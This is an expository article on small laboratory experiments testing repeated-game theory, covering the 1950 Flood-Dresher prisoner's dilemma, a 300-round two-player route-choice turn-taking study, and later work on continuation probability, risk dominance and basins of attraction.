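# Testing game theory with small laboratory experiments: sample sizes, exploration and punishment in repeated games

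## What a repeated-game experiment tests

In a repeated-game experiment, the same people play one game with each other many times in a laboratory, usually for money. The experimenter records every choice and compares the results with the predictions of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Researchers use these experiments to study how cooperation begins between people who cannot make a binding agreement, and what sustains it when each of them could earn more in the next round by not cooperating. Many of the experiments have few participants, even when each pair makes hundreds of decisions in an afternoon. The first experiment of this kind, in 1950, had only one pair.

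### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game, in this sense, consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The most studied example is the prisoner's dilemma. Its name refers to a story about two arrested accomplices whom a prosecutor tempts, separately, to confess. In the laboratory version two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. Haret (2023), in *Tomorrow & Tomorrow & Tomorrow*, a set of university lectures, uses these payoffs, with the first player's number first in each cell:

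| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, which is one that gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. The same is true for the second player. If both defect, they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about how the other person thinks.

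Most games have no dominant strategies, so theorists need a broader idea of a solution. They usually use the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once. Mutual defection passes this test, but mutual cooperation fails because each player, on hearing that the other planned to cooperate, would defect to get 3 instead of 2.

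It is less obvious why real people would play an equilibrium. Holt and Roth describe several interpretations of equilibrium. It can be the advice one would give to perfectly rational players, an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, or the point where people settle after adjusting to one another for a while. An experimenter has to decide which interpretation to test. If equilibrium is a resting point, odd choices in the first few rounds are not evidence against it, and the experiment must run long enough for players to adjust.

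### What repetition changes

The stage game is the game that the players face in each round, and a match is one sequence of rounds between the same players (economists also say "supergame"). A strategy for a match is a complete rule for what the player will do after anything that might have happened so far. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* puts the number of strategies in a five-round prisoner's dilemma at over two billion for each player. The figure follows from counting the decisions a strategy must cover. A player needs one decision for the first round, two for the second (one for each thing the other player may have done), then four, eight and sixteen. That makes 31 two-way decisions, and 2 to the power of 31 is about 2.1 billion.

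Defecting against some of these rules can lower a player's total payoff. One such rule, called "grim", is to cooperate until the other player first defects and then defect for the rest of the match. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, a player who always defects against grim earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. A player who always cooperates earns 20. So always defecting is not dominant in the match, even though defecting is dominant in the stage game.

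But if both players know which round is the last, cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because there is no later round for their choices to affect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change the last one, and they defect there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. By this argument, called backward induction, the only equilibrium play in a prisoner's dilemma of any known length is defection in every round.

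The argument works only if there is a last round to start from. Suppose instead that after each round there is a fixed chance, called the continuation probability, that the match goes on for another. A player who defects against a grim opponent then gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round. If two grim players can expect at least one more round on average, they are in equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and both cooperate throughout.

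Grim is only one of many possibilities. According to the folk theorem (so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it), once the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if each player averages more than they could guarantee themselves against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the matrix above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Steady cooperation gives both players more than that. So does an arrangement in which one player defects every fourth round while the other keeps cooperating, since the first averages 2.25 and the second 1.5. Constant defection is also still an equilibrium.

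A match of uncertain length can have many equilibria, so a pair can cooperate, or defect from start to finish, without contradicting the theory. An experiment can show which of these equilibria people reach, if any, and how they get there.

### Doing the same thing and taking turns

In the matrix above, two players do best together when both cooperate in every round, which gives each of them 2 per round. If they instead took turns defecting while the other cooperated, each would get 3 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 1.5. If the 3 is raised to 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is still dominant and mutual defection is still worse for both than mutual cooperation. But alternating now gives each player an average of 2.5, so two players who cooperate in every round earn less than they could.

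The two kinds of game differ in whether the payoff for joint cooperation is at least the average of the best and the worst payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers include this condition in the definition of the prisoner's dilemma, which excludes the second kind of game. When the condition fails, the better form of cooperation is for the players to take turns in the better and the worse role.

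Turn-taking is harder to start than mutual cooperation, which only requires each person to make the obvious friendly choice. To take turns, two people who cannot talk have to make different choices in the same round, settle who gets the better role first, and then swap. Whoever accepts the worse role first earns less in that round without knowing whether the other person has understood or will return the favour.

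A turn-taking pair gets unequal payoffs in any one round and equal payoffs over two. In a game with unequal positions, by contrast, the players have different payoffs or powers from the start, and swapping choices does not swap their positions. The argument for defecting still holds despite such inequality, because it doesn't depend on comparing one player's payoff with the other's. But the players may well make that comparison, as two men did in the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma.

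### One pair, one hundred rounds

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. In January 1950 they wanted to know whether people would arrive at the equilibrium that Nash had just defined, so they designed a game whose equilibrium was clearly bad for both players and persuaded two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John D. Williams of RAND. Flood described the experiment in a RAND memorandum in 1952 and published it with five others in *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958).

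Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reproduces the payoffs, which were in pennies. Alchian's number comes first:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The labels "cooperate" and "defect" were added later. The two men chose between numbered rows and columns, and these choices were their only communication. Defecting was the dominant strategy for each man in the stage game. Over 100 rounds, constant defection by both would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. If they had taken turns defecting while the other cooperated, Alchian would have averaged nothing per round and Williams half a penny, the same as if both had always defected.

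They did not defect throughout. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Haret, who draws on William Poundstone's popular book about the game, puts the number of rounds in which both cooperated at 60. Those three figures determine all the others:

| Outcome | Rounds | Alchian's pennies | Williams's pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
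| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Williams cooperated | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Only Alchian cooperated | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **65** |

The totals help check the second-hand counts. They exactly match the players' earnings of 40 and 65 cents, which Roth reports from Flood's own accounts.

Both men also wrote a comment on every round, and the comments help explain their choices. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw the value of cooperation early and started cooperating. After about ten rounds they were both mostly cooperating, but Alchian still defected now and then, and Williams usually responded by defecting in the next round. Alchian's notes suggest that he defected because joint cooperation paid Williams twice as much as it paid him, and he wanted the difference made up. "He won't share," he wrote,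 in a passage that Yudkowsky (2009) quotes in *Fairness vs. Goodness*. Without the notes, his choices could be read as attempts to gain an extra half-penny. Williams thought his partner was spoiling a good arrangement, and wrote: "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way." Elsewhere he called Alchian a "stinker" and a "knave".

The payoffs supported two ideas of an equal split. For the players to earn equal amounts, Alchian would have had to defect unpunished in one round out of five, with both cooperating in the other four. Each would then have finished with 60 cents, for a joint total of $1.20, compared with $1.50 under full cooperation. Full cooperation was equal in a different sense, since it gave each man half a penny more per round than constant defection. They could negotiate only by cooperating and defecting, and the dispute cost them money. Alchian earned 40 cents, less than he would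 have under either arrangement, and the joint total was $1.05.

Alchian and Williams eventually settled down, both cooperating in every round from 83 to 98. Both had been thinking about the end of the game, when no retaliation could follow, and Alchian was anxious to defect before Williams did. He defected in round 99. According to Stanford University, both men defected in round 100, but a reader commenting on the log that Yudkowsky discusses says Williams cooperated to the end.

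### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that players tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a split-the-difference principle would describe such games better. They showed a draft to Nash, who disagreed, and they printed his reply.

Nash's main point was that the experiment was "one large multimove game", as Roth quotes him, rather than 100 trials of a small one. A strategy in the large game covers all the rounds and includes reactions to what the other player has done, and there was "much too much interaction" between rounds to treat them as separate tests. Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the large game. But he described a pair of grim strategies, under which both players cooperate until one of them defects, that were very nearly in equilibrium and would be fully so if the match had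 no definite end. Since nobody could be expected to reason backwards through 100 rounds, he thought one should look for something close to this behaviour, with some aggression near the end and a few probing defections along the way.

The payoffs show how close "very nearly" is. Against a grim opponent, who answers any defection by defecting in every later round, either man would have done best to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. That would have raised Alchian's earnings from 50 cents to 50½ and Williams's from $1.00 to $1.01. The gain is one per cent for each, so the theory fails only slightly if players pass it up.

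Nash was surely right about the stage game. We can't tell from the match how Alchian and Williams would have played a single round against someone they would never meet again. Only round 100, the last, came close to such a game, and accounts of that round differ. Flood and Dresher had a stronger case about the 100-round game as a whole. Its exact equilibrium was constant defection, and the players came nowhere near it. They didn't play Nash's alternative, the grim strategy, either. Two grim players would never have cooperated again after the first defection, but Williams repeatedly punished and then went back to cooperating. Nash himself was struck by how inefficiently the two had collected their rewards. Flood and Dresher replied that his comments did not change their interpretation.

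As a remedy, Nash proposed rotating the partners and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. He expected this to produce quite different results. Four years later he and three co-authors, reporting experiments of their own, advised against keeping the same players together, because people then treat a run of games as a single play of a more complicated one. This is sound advice for testing the equilibrium of the stage game, but an experimenter studying how two people build and defend cooperation needs fixed partners who see each other's choices, and must then derive predictions for the whole match.

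The same 1954 paper recommended games with unequal payoffs because players of a symmetrical game can too easily settle on an obviously fair division. The match between Alchian and Williams casts some doubt on that recommendation, since its unequal payoffs led the two men to quarrel about fairness.

### What one pair can establish

A single pair of players can show that something happens. If a theory implies that two people who understand the payoffs will never cooperate when defection is the only equilibrium, one clear counterexample refutes it, and Alchian and Williams are unlikely to have misread a payoff table with four cells. The players' comments also show that one player can defect to even out earnings and the other can take it as plain selfishness.

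But Flood and Dresher's hypothesis was about what players *tend* to do, which is a claim about frequency. One pair provides almost no evidence about frequency, however many rounds it plays. An independent observation is a pair, group or session whose outcome cannot have been influenced by any other in the data. The 100 rounds are not independent, because each man was responding to what the other had just done. In statistical terms, Nash's complaint about interaction is that the experiment has a sample size of one. The 60 rounds of joint cooperation describe this pair precisely but cannot be used to estimate how often people in general cooperate, because a second pair might have settled into mutual defection in round 3.

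With only one pair, we also cannot tell whether a player's choices came from his character or his role in the game. Alchian, who kept defecting, had the worse payoffs. Perhaps anyone in his role would have done the same, or perhaps he cared about equal shares more than most people do. Having the two men swap roles would have helped to distinguish these explanations, and having many different people play each role would have helped more. We also do not know how writing comments affected their play. People who have to justify every move on paper may play differently, and there was no comparison pair that played without writing comments.

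The low stakes were a further weakness. Each player would have earned only 50 cents more in total if both had always cooperated than if both had always defected. Roth reports that other researchers followed up the experiment at the end of the 1950s, also with real money, and that some of their observations made them wonder whether very small payments differ much from imaginary ones.

Evidence about frequency had to come from other experiments. Howard Raiffa, another early game theorist, ran informal experiments with the same kind of game at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects followed backward induction, though he left this finding out of his more accessible publications. Many later experiments have reproduced the basic result. Holt and Roth summarize them as showing that players often cooperate, at least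 to some degree, but that their cooperation is unstable and hard to maintain.

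## A worked example: pairs choosing between two routes for 300 rounds

*How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, published by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues in 2005, reports an experiment in which two players can cooperate only by taking turns, unlike Alchian and Williams, who could cooperate by making the same choice in every round. Since the 1920s economists have proposed charging drivers to use crowded roads. Helbing and colleagues wanted to know whether drivers who face the same choice every day might learn to share the roads efficiently without a charge.

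Stark, Helbing and colleagues (2008) re-examined the same 24 pairs in *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game* and included an example of the players' instructions. The two accounts give the same results but differ in some details of the procedure.

### The game

In each round, both players choose between a freeway and a side road. A player on the freeway gets 600 points minus 300 for every player on it, and a player on the side road loses 100 points for every player on it. That gives these payoffs, with the first player's number first:

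| | Second player takes the freeway | Second player takes the side road |
|---|---|---|
| **First player takes the freeway** | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| **First player takes the side road** | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

If the other player takes the freeway, a player gets 0 for taking it too and −100 for taking the side road. If the other player takes the side road, a player gets 300 for taking the freeway and −200 for taking the side road. The freeway is therefore a dominant strategy, and two players who both choose it get 0 each.

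The pair earns the most when the players take different roads, because 300 and −100 add up to 200 points. But one player gets all the benefit. If they swap roads after every round, each gets 300 in one round and −100 in the next, an average of 100 per round.

This game resembles a prisoner's dilemma but isn't one, because the players would not gain if both gave up their dominant strategy. They would end up on the side road at −200 each, the worst result in the table. As Stark and colleagues point out, in a single round one player can do better than on a shared freeway only if the other does worse. Both players can gain only over two or more rounds.

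To start taking turns, one player has to take the side road while the other is on the freeway. The first player loses 100 points compared with staying on the freeway, and the other gets 300. If the other player never returns the favour, the first stays 400 points behind. Once a pair has begun to alternate, each player may also be tempted to cheat. A player who alternates properly earns 200 points over two rounds, but one who stays on the freeway for both rounds while the other keeps alternating earns 300.

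The researchers had good reason to use so few players, because in their model the number of drivers on the freeway at equilibrium differs from the number that would be best for the group, and this difference becomes a smaller share of all drivers as the group grows. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 choose between two roads for 200 rounds. Each group would earn 180 points per round at equilibrium and 181 with the best possible split, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether people were moving towards the equilibrium or the best split. With two players and the payoffs above, the pair gets 0 points at equilibrium and 200 at best.

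### What the players knew and what they earned

Helbing and colleagues ran more than 80 route choice experiments with different set-ups, and no one took part in more than one. The results here come from 24 experiments with two players each. Two pairs played at the same time, and the four people then played another game together. The players were not allowed to communicate. Each pair is one independent observation, so the sample size is 24, although the players made more than 14,000 choices.

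Players read in the printed handout that both would get 0 points if both took the freeway. If only one did, they would average 100 points, with the freeway driver profiting at the other's expense. They also read that every participant could reach up to 100 points per decision on average. The handout did not include the figures 300, −100 and −200, or the payoffs if both took the side road. Players had to learn these by playing, so in round 1 they could not have been sure that the freeway was dominant. After each round they saw their own payoff, which was enough to work out the other player's choice.

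The two accounts describe the end of the match differently. According to the 2005 paper, players heard that their pay would depend on the points they collected in "at least 300 rounds". The handout has "after 300 rounds", which would have let players identify the last round. The accounts also leave it unclear which pairs received a hint to vary their choices.

Every 100 points were worth one euro cent. An offer cost the person who made it one cent and earned the person who received it three. Two players who took turns perfectly for 300 rounds would each have collected 30,000 points, or 3 euros, while a pair that never left the freeway would have earned nothing from the game.

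### How the pairs played

In the first 50 rounds, the players' average payoffs clustered near 0, as expected if both players in a pair usually took the freeway. Between rounds 250 and 300, they clustered near 100. Helbing and colleagues report that 17 of the 24 pairs began taking turns and kept doing so.

The usual pattern was to swap after every round, but three of the 24 pairs used longer cycles, in which a player could keep the freeway for several rounds before giving it up. Longer cycles also average 100 points per round if the turns are equal, but they require more patience because the player on the side road falls another 400 points behind each round.

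Stark and colleagues report that players averaged 63.96 points per round over the whole match, or about 1.92 euros for 300 rounds. The two players must have been on different roads at least 64 per cent of the time, because only those rounds earn the pair points. But not all of those rounds were cooperative. If 17 pairs had alternated perfectly from the first round and the other seven had earned nothing, the average would have been 71. Payoffs in the first 50 rounds were mostly much lower than perfect alternation would give, so some of the points probably came from rounds in which one player happened to be on the side road without any arrangement between the two. Average payoff is therefore a poor measure of turn-taking. A pair in which the same person always took the side road would average 100, the same as a pair that alternated perfectly.

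The choices of individual pairs are more informative. Helbing and colleagues chart every round of one pair that eventually succeeded. Player 2 seldom changed roads between rounds 50 and 150, and the researchers suggest that unreturned offers may have discouraged this player from making more. They also tracked how often a player who had just had the freeway alone moved to the side road in the next round, as someone who takes turns after every round always does. Neither player was doing this at all after about the first 60 rounds, but both were doing it every time by round 240. Stable alternation began at about round 220, leaving about 80 rounds at 100 points per player per round, or 80 cents each.

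In the failed pair shown in the charts, player 1 rarely left the freeway. The pair therefore had few cooperative episodes, in which the players swap roads once over two successive rounds, and none of these grew into a lasting pattern. Player 1 finished with more points than player 2 because every time player 2 tried the side road alone, player 1 gained 300 points and player 2 lost 100. Player 1 had little reason to change if the aim was to stay ahead. We can't tell from the charts whether that was the aim, or whether player 1 never saw what player 2 might be offering.

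Selten and colleagues similarly found that, in every session with their groups of 18, players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Players in that game could gain almost nothing by coordinating their changes, so staying put was sensible. In the two-player game, a player who stays put earns more than the other player, but both can end up with less than they could have had.

### People and simulated players

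The full title of the 2005 paper ends with "in a Congestion Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma". The congestion game is the route game, and people played only that one. For the prisoner's dilemma, Helbing and colleagues simulated players that dropped responses that had been yielding less than their recent average, and occasionally tried something at random.

The researchers simulated two versions of the game. In both, joint cooperation gives each player 0, joint defection gives each −200, and a player who cooperates while the other defects gets −300. The lone defector gets 100 in one version, where the pair does best by cooperating steadily, and 500 in the other, where the pair does best by taking turns defecting. In the runs the paper shows, the simulated players learned the better form of cooperation in each version, as the researchers had predicted.

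So a simple learning rule can produce both kinds of cooperation, but the simulations don't show whether people would do the same. The researchers also simulated the route game and got charts much like those of the human pairs. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because they proposed the learning rule already knowing how people had behaved, after a standard set of equations had wrongly predicted that players would stay on the freeway. Lasting turn-taking also never appeared without random experimentation, and they gave the simulated players enough of it to produce turn-taking.

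Sibly and Tisdell (2018), in *Cooperation and turn taking in finitely-repeated prisoners' dilemmas*, later had people play a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which taking turns is the efficient form of cooperation. Half of the pairs took turns, and 37.5 per cent of all pairs did so until the final round. Turn-taking was less common than steady cooperation was in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The simulated result therefore holds for some human pairs, but far from all.

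In a later study, *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) tested two games that rank the four payoffs in the same order as the route game. In each, 16 pairs who could not communicate played 30 rounds. Each player got 11 points if both took the dominant choice and nothing if neither did. If they split, the payoffs were 20 and 10 in one game and 29 and 1 in the other, so taking turns earned each player an average of 15 points a round in both. Eleven pairs (69 per cent) took turns in the 20-and-10 game and nine (56 per cent) in the 29-and-1 game. Four switches in a row were enough to count as turn-taking, which is a looser measure than lasting cooperation. Still, these shares are not far from the 71 per cent in the original experiment, and the pairs played only a tenth as many rounds.

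These players may have been faster because they understood the game from the start. They had to answer every question in a quiz about the instructions before they could begin, whereas Helbing's players had to discover several of the payoffs for themselves. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in other ways too. Smaller losses from making an offer are a less likely explanation. In the 20-and-10 game, a player lost one point by making an offer, while successful turn-taking gained each player an average of four points per round. But in the 29-and-1 game, a player lost ten points for the same gain, a worse ratio than in the route game, where an offer lost 100 points and turn-taking gained 100. More than half the pairs in the 29-and-1 game still took turns.

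### Small payments and a fixed stopping point

Three euros is very little for 300 decisions. Selten and colleagues, also in Germany, paid by the point too, but a player who earned the equilibrium payoff in all 200 rounds of their experiment would have received about 43 German marks (22 euros), a third of it as a fixed payment. Helbing and colleagues describe their cents as "additional" payment, so their players may also have received a fixed sum, but the players' choices in the game hardly affected their income.

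The small stakes could have pushed the results either way. When an offer costs one cent, people may make offers out of curiosity or boredom, and a pair might stumble on turn-taking that it wouldn't have risked trying for serious money. But a player with almost nothing to gain may keep clicking on the freeway rather than look for a better pattern. Some players may also have cared more about finishing ahead of the other person than about the money, which would favour the freeway too. The experiment had only one rate of pay for these pairs, so it cannot separate these effects.

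The stopping point affects the count of successes more directly. The seven pairs that had not established lasting turn-taking by the end of the experiment might have done so later. The researchers' estimate of the waiting time implies that pairs who seldom change roads can need far more than 300 rounds. Some of the 17 successful pairs might also have stopped taking turns if they had continued. The figure of 17 out of 24 is therefore specific to matches of about 300 rounds. If the experimenters had stopped at round 200, they would have had to count the successful pair described above as a failure.

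## Deriving a prediction that the experiment can contradict

The count of 17 successful pairs out of 24 neither supports nor refutes game theory by itself. A match of uncertain length has many equilibria, so the theory would also have been compatible with 24 successes or with none. Before seeing the data, an experimenter who wants to test the theory has to find conditions under which it rules out some outcomes.

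### Rival predictions in points

In the route game, two players who both take the freeway score 0 each, and two who both take the side road score −200 each. If they split, the one on the freeway scores 300 and the other scores −100. The one-round equilibrium predicts 0 points per round and turn-taking predicts an average of 100 per player, but players who choose at random can also average more than 0.

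Suppose each player takes the freeway with the same probability p in every round, regardless of earlier rounds. A player is alone on the freeway with probability p(1 − p), alone on the side road with the same probability, and shares the side road with probability (1 − p)². The average payoff is 300p(1 − p) − 100p(1 − p) − 200(1 − p)², which simplifies to 200(1 − p)(2p − 1). Its maximum is 25 points, at p = 3/4.

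| How the pair plays | Points per player per round | Share of rounds on different roads |
|---|---|---|
| Both always take the freeway | 0 and 0 | None |
| Both randomise, freeway with probability 3/4 | 25 and 25 | 3 in 8 |
| They take turns | 100 and 100 | All |
| The same player always gives way | 300 and −100 | All |

The last two rows have the same average, so an experimenter should state predictions for each player separately.

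Chance will move a randomising pair's average away from exactly 25. With p at 3/4, the pair's average payoff in a single round has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 75 points, so its average over 50 rounds has a standard deviation of about 11. Such a pair would average above 46 only about once in 40 times. In the last 50 rounds of the experiment by Helbing and colleagues, payoffs clustered near 100, far above what this kind of randomising would produce. A lower average is more ambiguous, because a pair that averages 24 over 50 rounds may have been randomising, or it may have shared the freeway for 38 rounds and taken turns for the last 12, and only the sequence of choices can show which.

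Helbing and colleagues also conjectured more generally that players tend to alternate when the two unequal payoffs add up to more than twice the better of the two equal payoffs, and otherwise tend to cooperate by making the same choice. The route game meets the condition for alternating, because 300 and −100 add up to 200 and the better equal payoff is 0. In the two prisoner's dilemmas that they simulated, joint cooperation gives each player 0. The unequal payoffs add up to −200 in one, so players should tend to cooperate jointly, and to 200 in the other, so they should tend to alternate.

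They suggest that theorists had largely overlooked this condition because they often classified games by the rank of the payoffs, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. When ranks replace points in the route game, the unequal payoffs are 4 and 2, which add up to exactly twice the 3 for a shared freeway, so taking turns appears to have no advantage.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conjecture about behaviour is hard to refute because "tend to" specifies no number. Half of the pairs in Sibly and Tisdell's prisoner's dilemma took turns, and it is unclear whether that counts as a success. A researcher could have judged the result if they had predicted beforehand that most pairs would alternate by a certain round.

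### When turn-taking is an equilibrium

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the continuation probability, which economists write as δ.

The calculation is simplest for steady cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Let R be the payoff for joint cooperation, P the payoff for joint defection, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Suppose that the other player follows the grim strategy. A match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a player who keeps cooperating can expect R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in any later rounds, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

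δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Grim is the harshest punishment available, so below this threshold no equilibrium can sustain steady cooperation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, built an experiment around this threshold. They set T at 50 points, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied the reward for joint cooperation. With R at 32, 40 or 48, the thresholds are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08. They combined each reward with a continuation probability (δ) of 1/2 or 3/4, giving six treatments (sets of conditions). Defection was the only equilibrium when R was 32 and δ was 1/2, so the theory ruled out cooperation by experienced players only in that treatment. The 266 students played between 23 and 77 matches each, changing partners at random. In that treatment, cooperation fell to about the level other researchers had found in single-round games.

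For turn-taking in the route game, the player to watch is the one whose turn it is to take the side road. Suppose that both players return to the freeway for good if either misses a turn. A player who refuses to give way then gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. A player who gives way loses 100 now and, if the match continues, gets 300 in the next round, after which the same two payoffs repeat. Giving way is worthwhile if

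−100 + 300δ ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 1/3.

The player whose turn it is to have the freeway has no incentive to leave it. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to stay on the freeway does best by staying there too.

When δ is below 1/3, no other arrangement can work either. A player who takes the side road gives up at least 100 points in that round. The two players together can expect at most 200δ/(1 − δ) points from the rest of the match, which is less than 100 for these values of δ, so even a player who collected all of it would not make up the loss. The theory therefore predicts that self-interested players will never take the side road in matches with a continuation probability of, for example, 1/4.

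Longer turns require a higher δ. If each player keeps the freeway for k rounds before giving it up, the condition becomes 3δᵏ ≥ 1, so the threshold for δ rises to 0.58 for turns of two rounds and to 0.80 for turns of five. An experiment with δ = 1/2 could therefore contradict the theory in a second way, if experienced pairs settled into turns of two rounds or more.

The 300-round experiment did not offer such a test, because the experimenters gave players no continuation probability. If players thought that round 300 was the last, backward induction rules out turn-taking, and the 17 successful pairs contradict exact equilibrium play by self-interested players. If players thought that the match might continue, those pairs' success is consistent with the theory. The two accounts of the instructions differ on this point, so the result is not clear evidence for or against the theory.

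A little evidence comes from games with a known continuation probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describes two prisoner's dilemmas that Dal Bó ran in 2005 with δ at 1/2. One allowed steady cooperation in equilibrium and the other allowed only alternation. Players jointly cooperated more in the first, and there were some signs of alternation in the second. In a later experiment, Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through so that only alternation remained possible in equilibrium. Cooperation quickly fell so low that it was hard to judge whether anyone was alternating. So the theory predicted where steady cooperation would disappear better than it predicted that alternation would replace it.

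### Which equilibrium players reach

Above the threshold, cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria, so theorists need another principle to choose between them. One candidate is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers usually consider only two strategies, grim and always defect. They call cooperation risk dominant if grim does better than always defect against someone who is equally likely to use either.

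Take the treatment of the 2011 experiment in which R was 40. These are a player's expected points over a whole match:

| | Other plays grim | Other always defects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim, δ = 1/2** | 80 | 37 | 58.5 |
| **Always defect, δ = 1/2** | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |
| **Grim, δ = 3/4** | 160 | 87 | 123.5 |
| **Always defect, δ = 3/4** | 125 | 100 | 112.5 |

Cooperation is an equilibrium at both continuation probabilities, because grim is a better reply to grim than always defecting is. But when δ is 1/2, a player who chooses grim over always defecting gains only 5 points if the other player also plays grim, and loses 13 if the other player always defects. If the two are equally likely, defecting has the higher expected payoff. When δ is 3/4, the gain rises to 35 points and the loss is still 13, so cooperation is risk dominant. In general, cooperation is risk dominant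 when δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). Unlike the equilibrium threshold, this condition depends on S, the payoff from cooperating when the other player defects.

The same numbers give a finer measure, which is how likely the other player must be to play grim before cooperating is worthwhile. This probability is 13/18, or 72 per cent, when δ is 1/2, and 27 per cent when δ is 3/4. Researchers call it the size of the basin of attraction of "always defect", because a player who thinks grim is less likely than this should defect. It is one half exactly where cooperation becomes risk dominant, and researchers set it to 1 when cooperation is not an equilibrium.

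For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 32 treatments. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round of a match:

| Treatments in which cooperation is | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| An equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

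Equilibrium theory is better at predicting where cooperation will fail than where it will succeed. Cooperation became rare after a few matches in treatments where it could not be an equilibrium, but only about half of the players cooperated in treatments where it could. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in single-round games.

Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation either, but the size of the basin helps predict it. In one treatment with δ at 0.875 and a basin of 0.05, 86 per cent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh match. In another with the same δ but a much greater loss from cooperating when the other player defects, the basin was 0.35. Cooperation was still risk dominant, but only about a third of players chose it. In the pooled data, cooperation reached high levels only when the basin was small.

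People were also 12 percentage points more likely to start a match by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually facing someone else. This makes sense if they were revising their estimate of how many others cooperate, which is the belief that the basin measures.

Most of the data behind these figures, covering 73 per cent of the people, came from papers that the two surveyors co-authored, although they report that the main results also hold in the other data. They could not tell whether the basin predicts cooperation better than a simpler index, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two are closely correlated in the existing treatments. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) proposes another measure, arguing that the basin gives the break-even belief but ignores how strongly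 the payoffs push players away from it on either side. His measure also predicted cooperation in the pooled data and among simple learning programs.

A more serious limit here is that steady cooperation pays more than alternation in all 32 treatments, so the survey provides no direct evidence about which equilibrium people reach when they have to take turns.

The arithmetic carries over easily. If two players in the route game already know who should give way first, that player risks 100 points on the chance that the other will take turns. At even odds, the risk is worth taking once δ reaches about 0.56. If matches last 300 rounds on average, a 1 in 300 chance of a cooperative partner is enough. By this measure, conditions in the original experiment were almost ideal, yet seven pairs failed. The most likely explanation is that the calculation leaves out the difficulty of discovering turn-taking,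 which a good forecast would have to include.

### What a failed prediction would mean

If an experimenter announces that the match will end after round 300 and pairs take turns anyway, a prediction has failed, but it rested on more than equilibrium. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, makes this point with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a version where the proposer can offer only half the money or a tenth of it, the usual prediction is that the proposer offers a tenth and the responder accepts. Weibull lists five assumptions behind this prediction: the responder prefers a tenth to nothing and acts on that preference, and the proposer knows this, prefers nine tenths to half, and acts accordingly. In experiments, many responders reject small offers. Weibull concludes that the first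 assumption is often false, and that such rejections are not evidence against equilibrium play in the game the players believe they are in.

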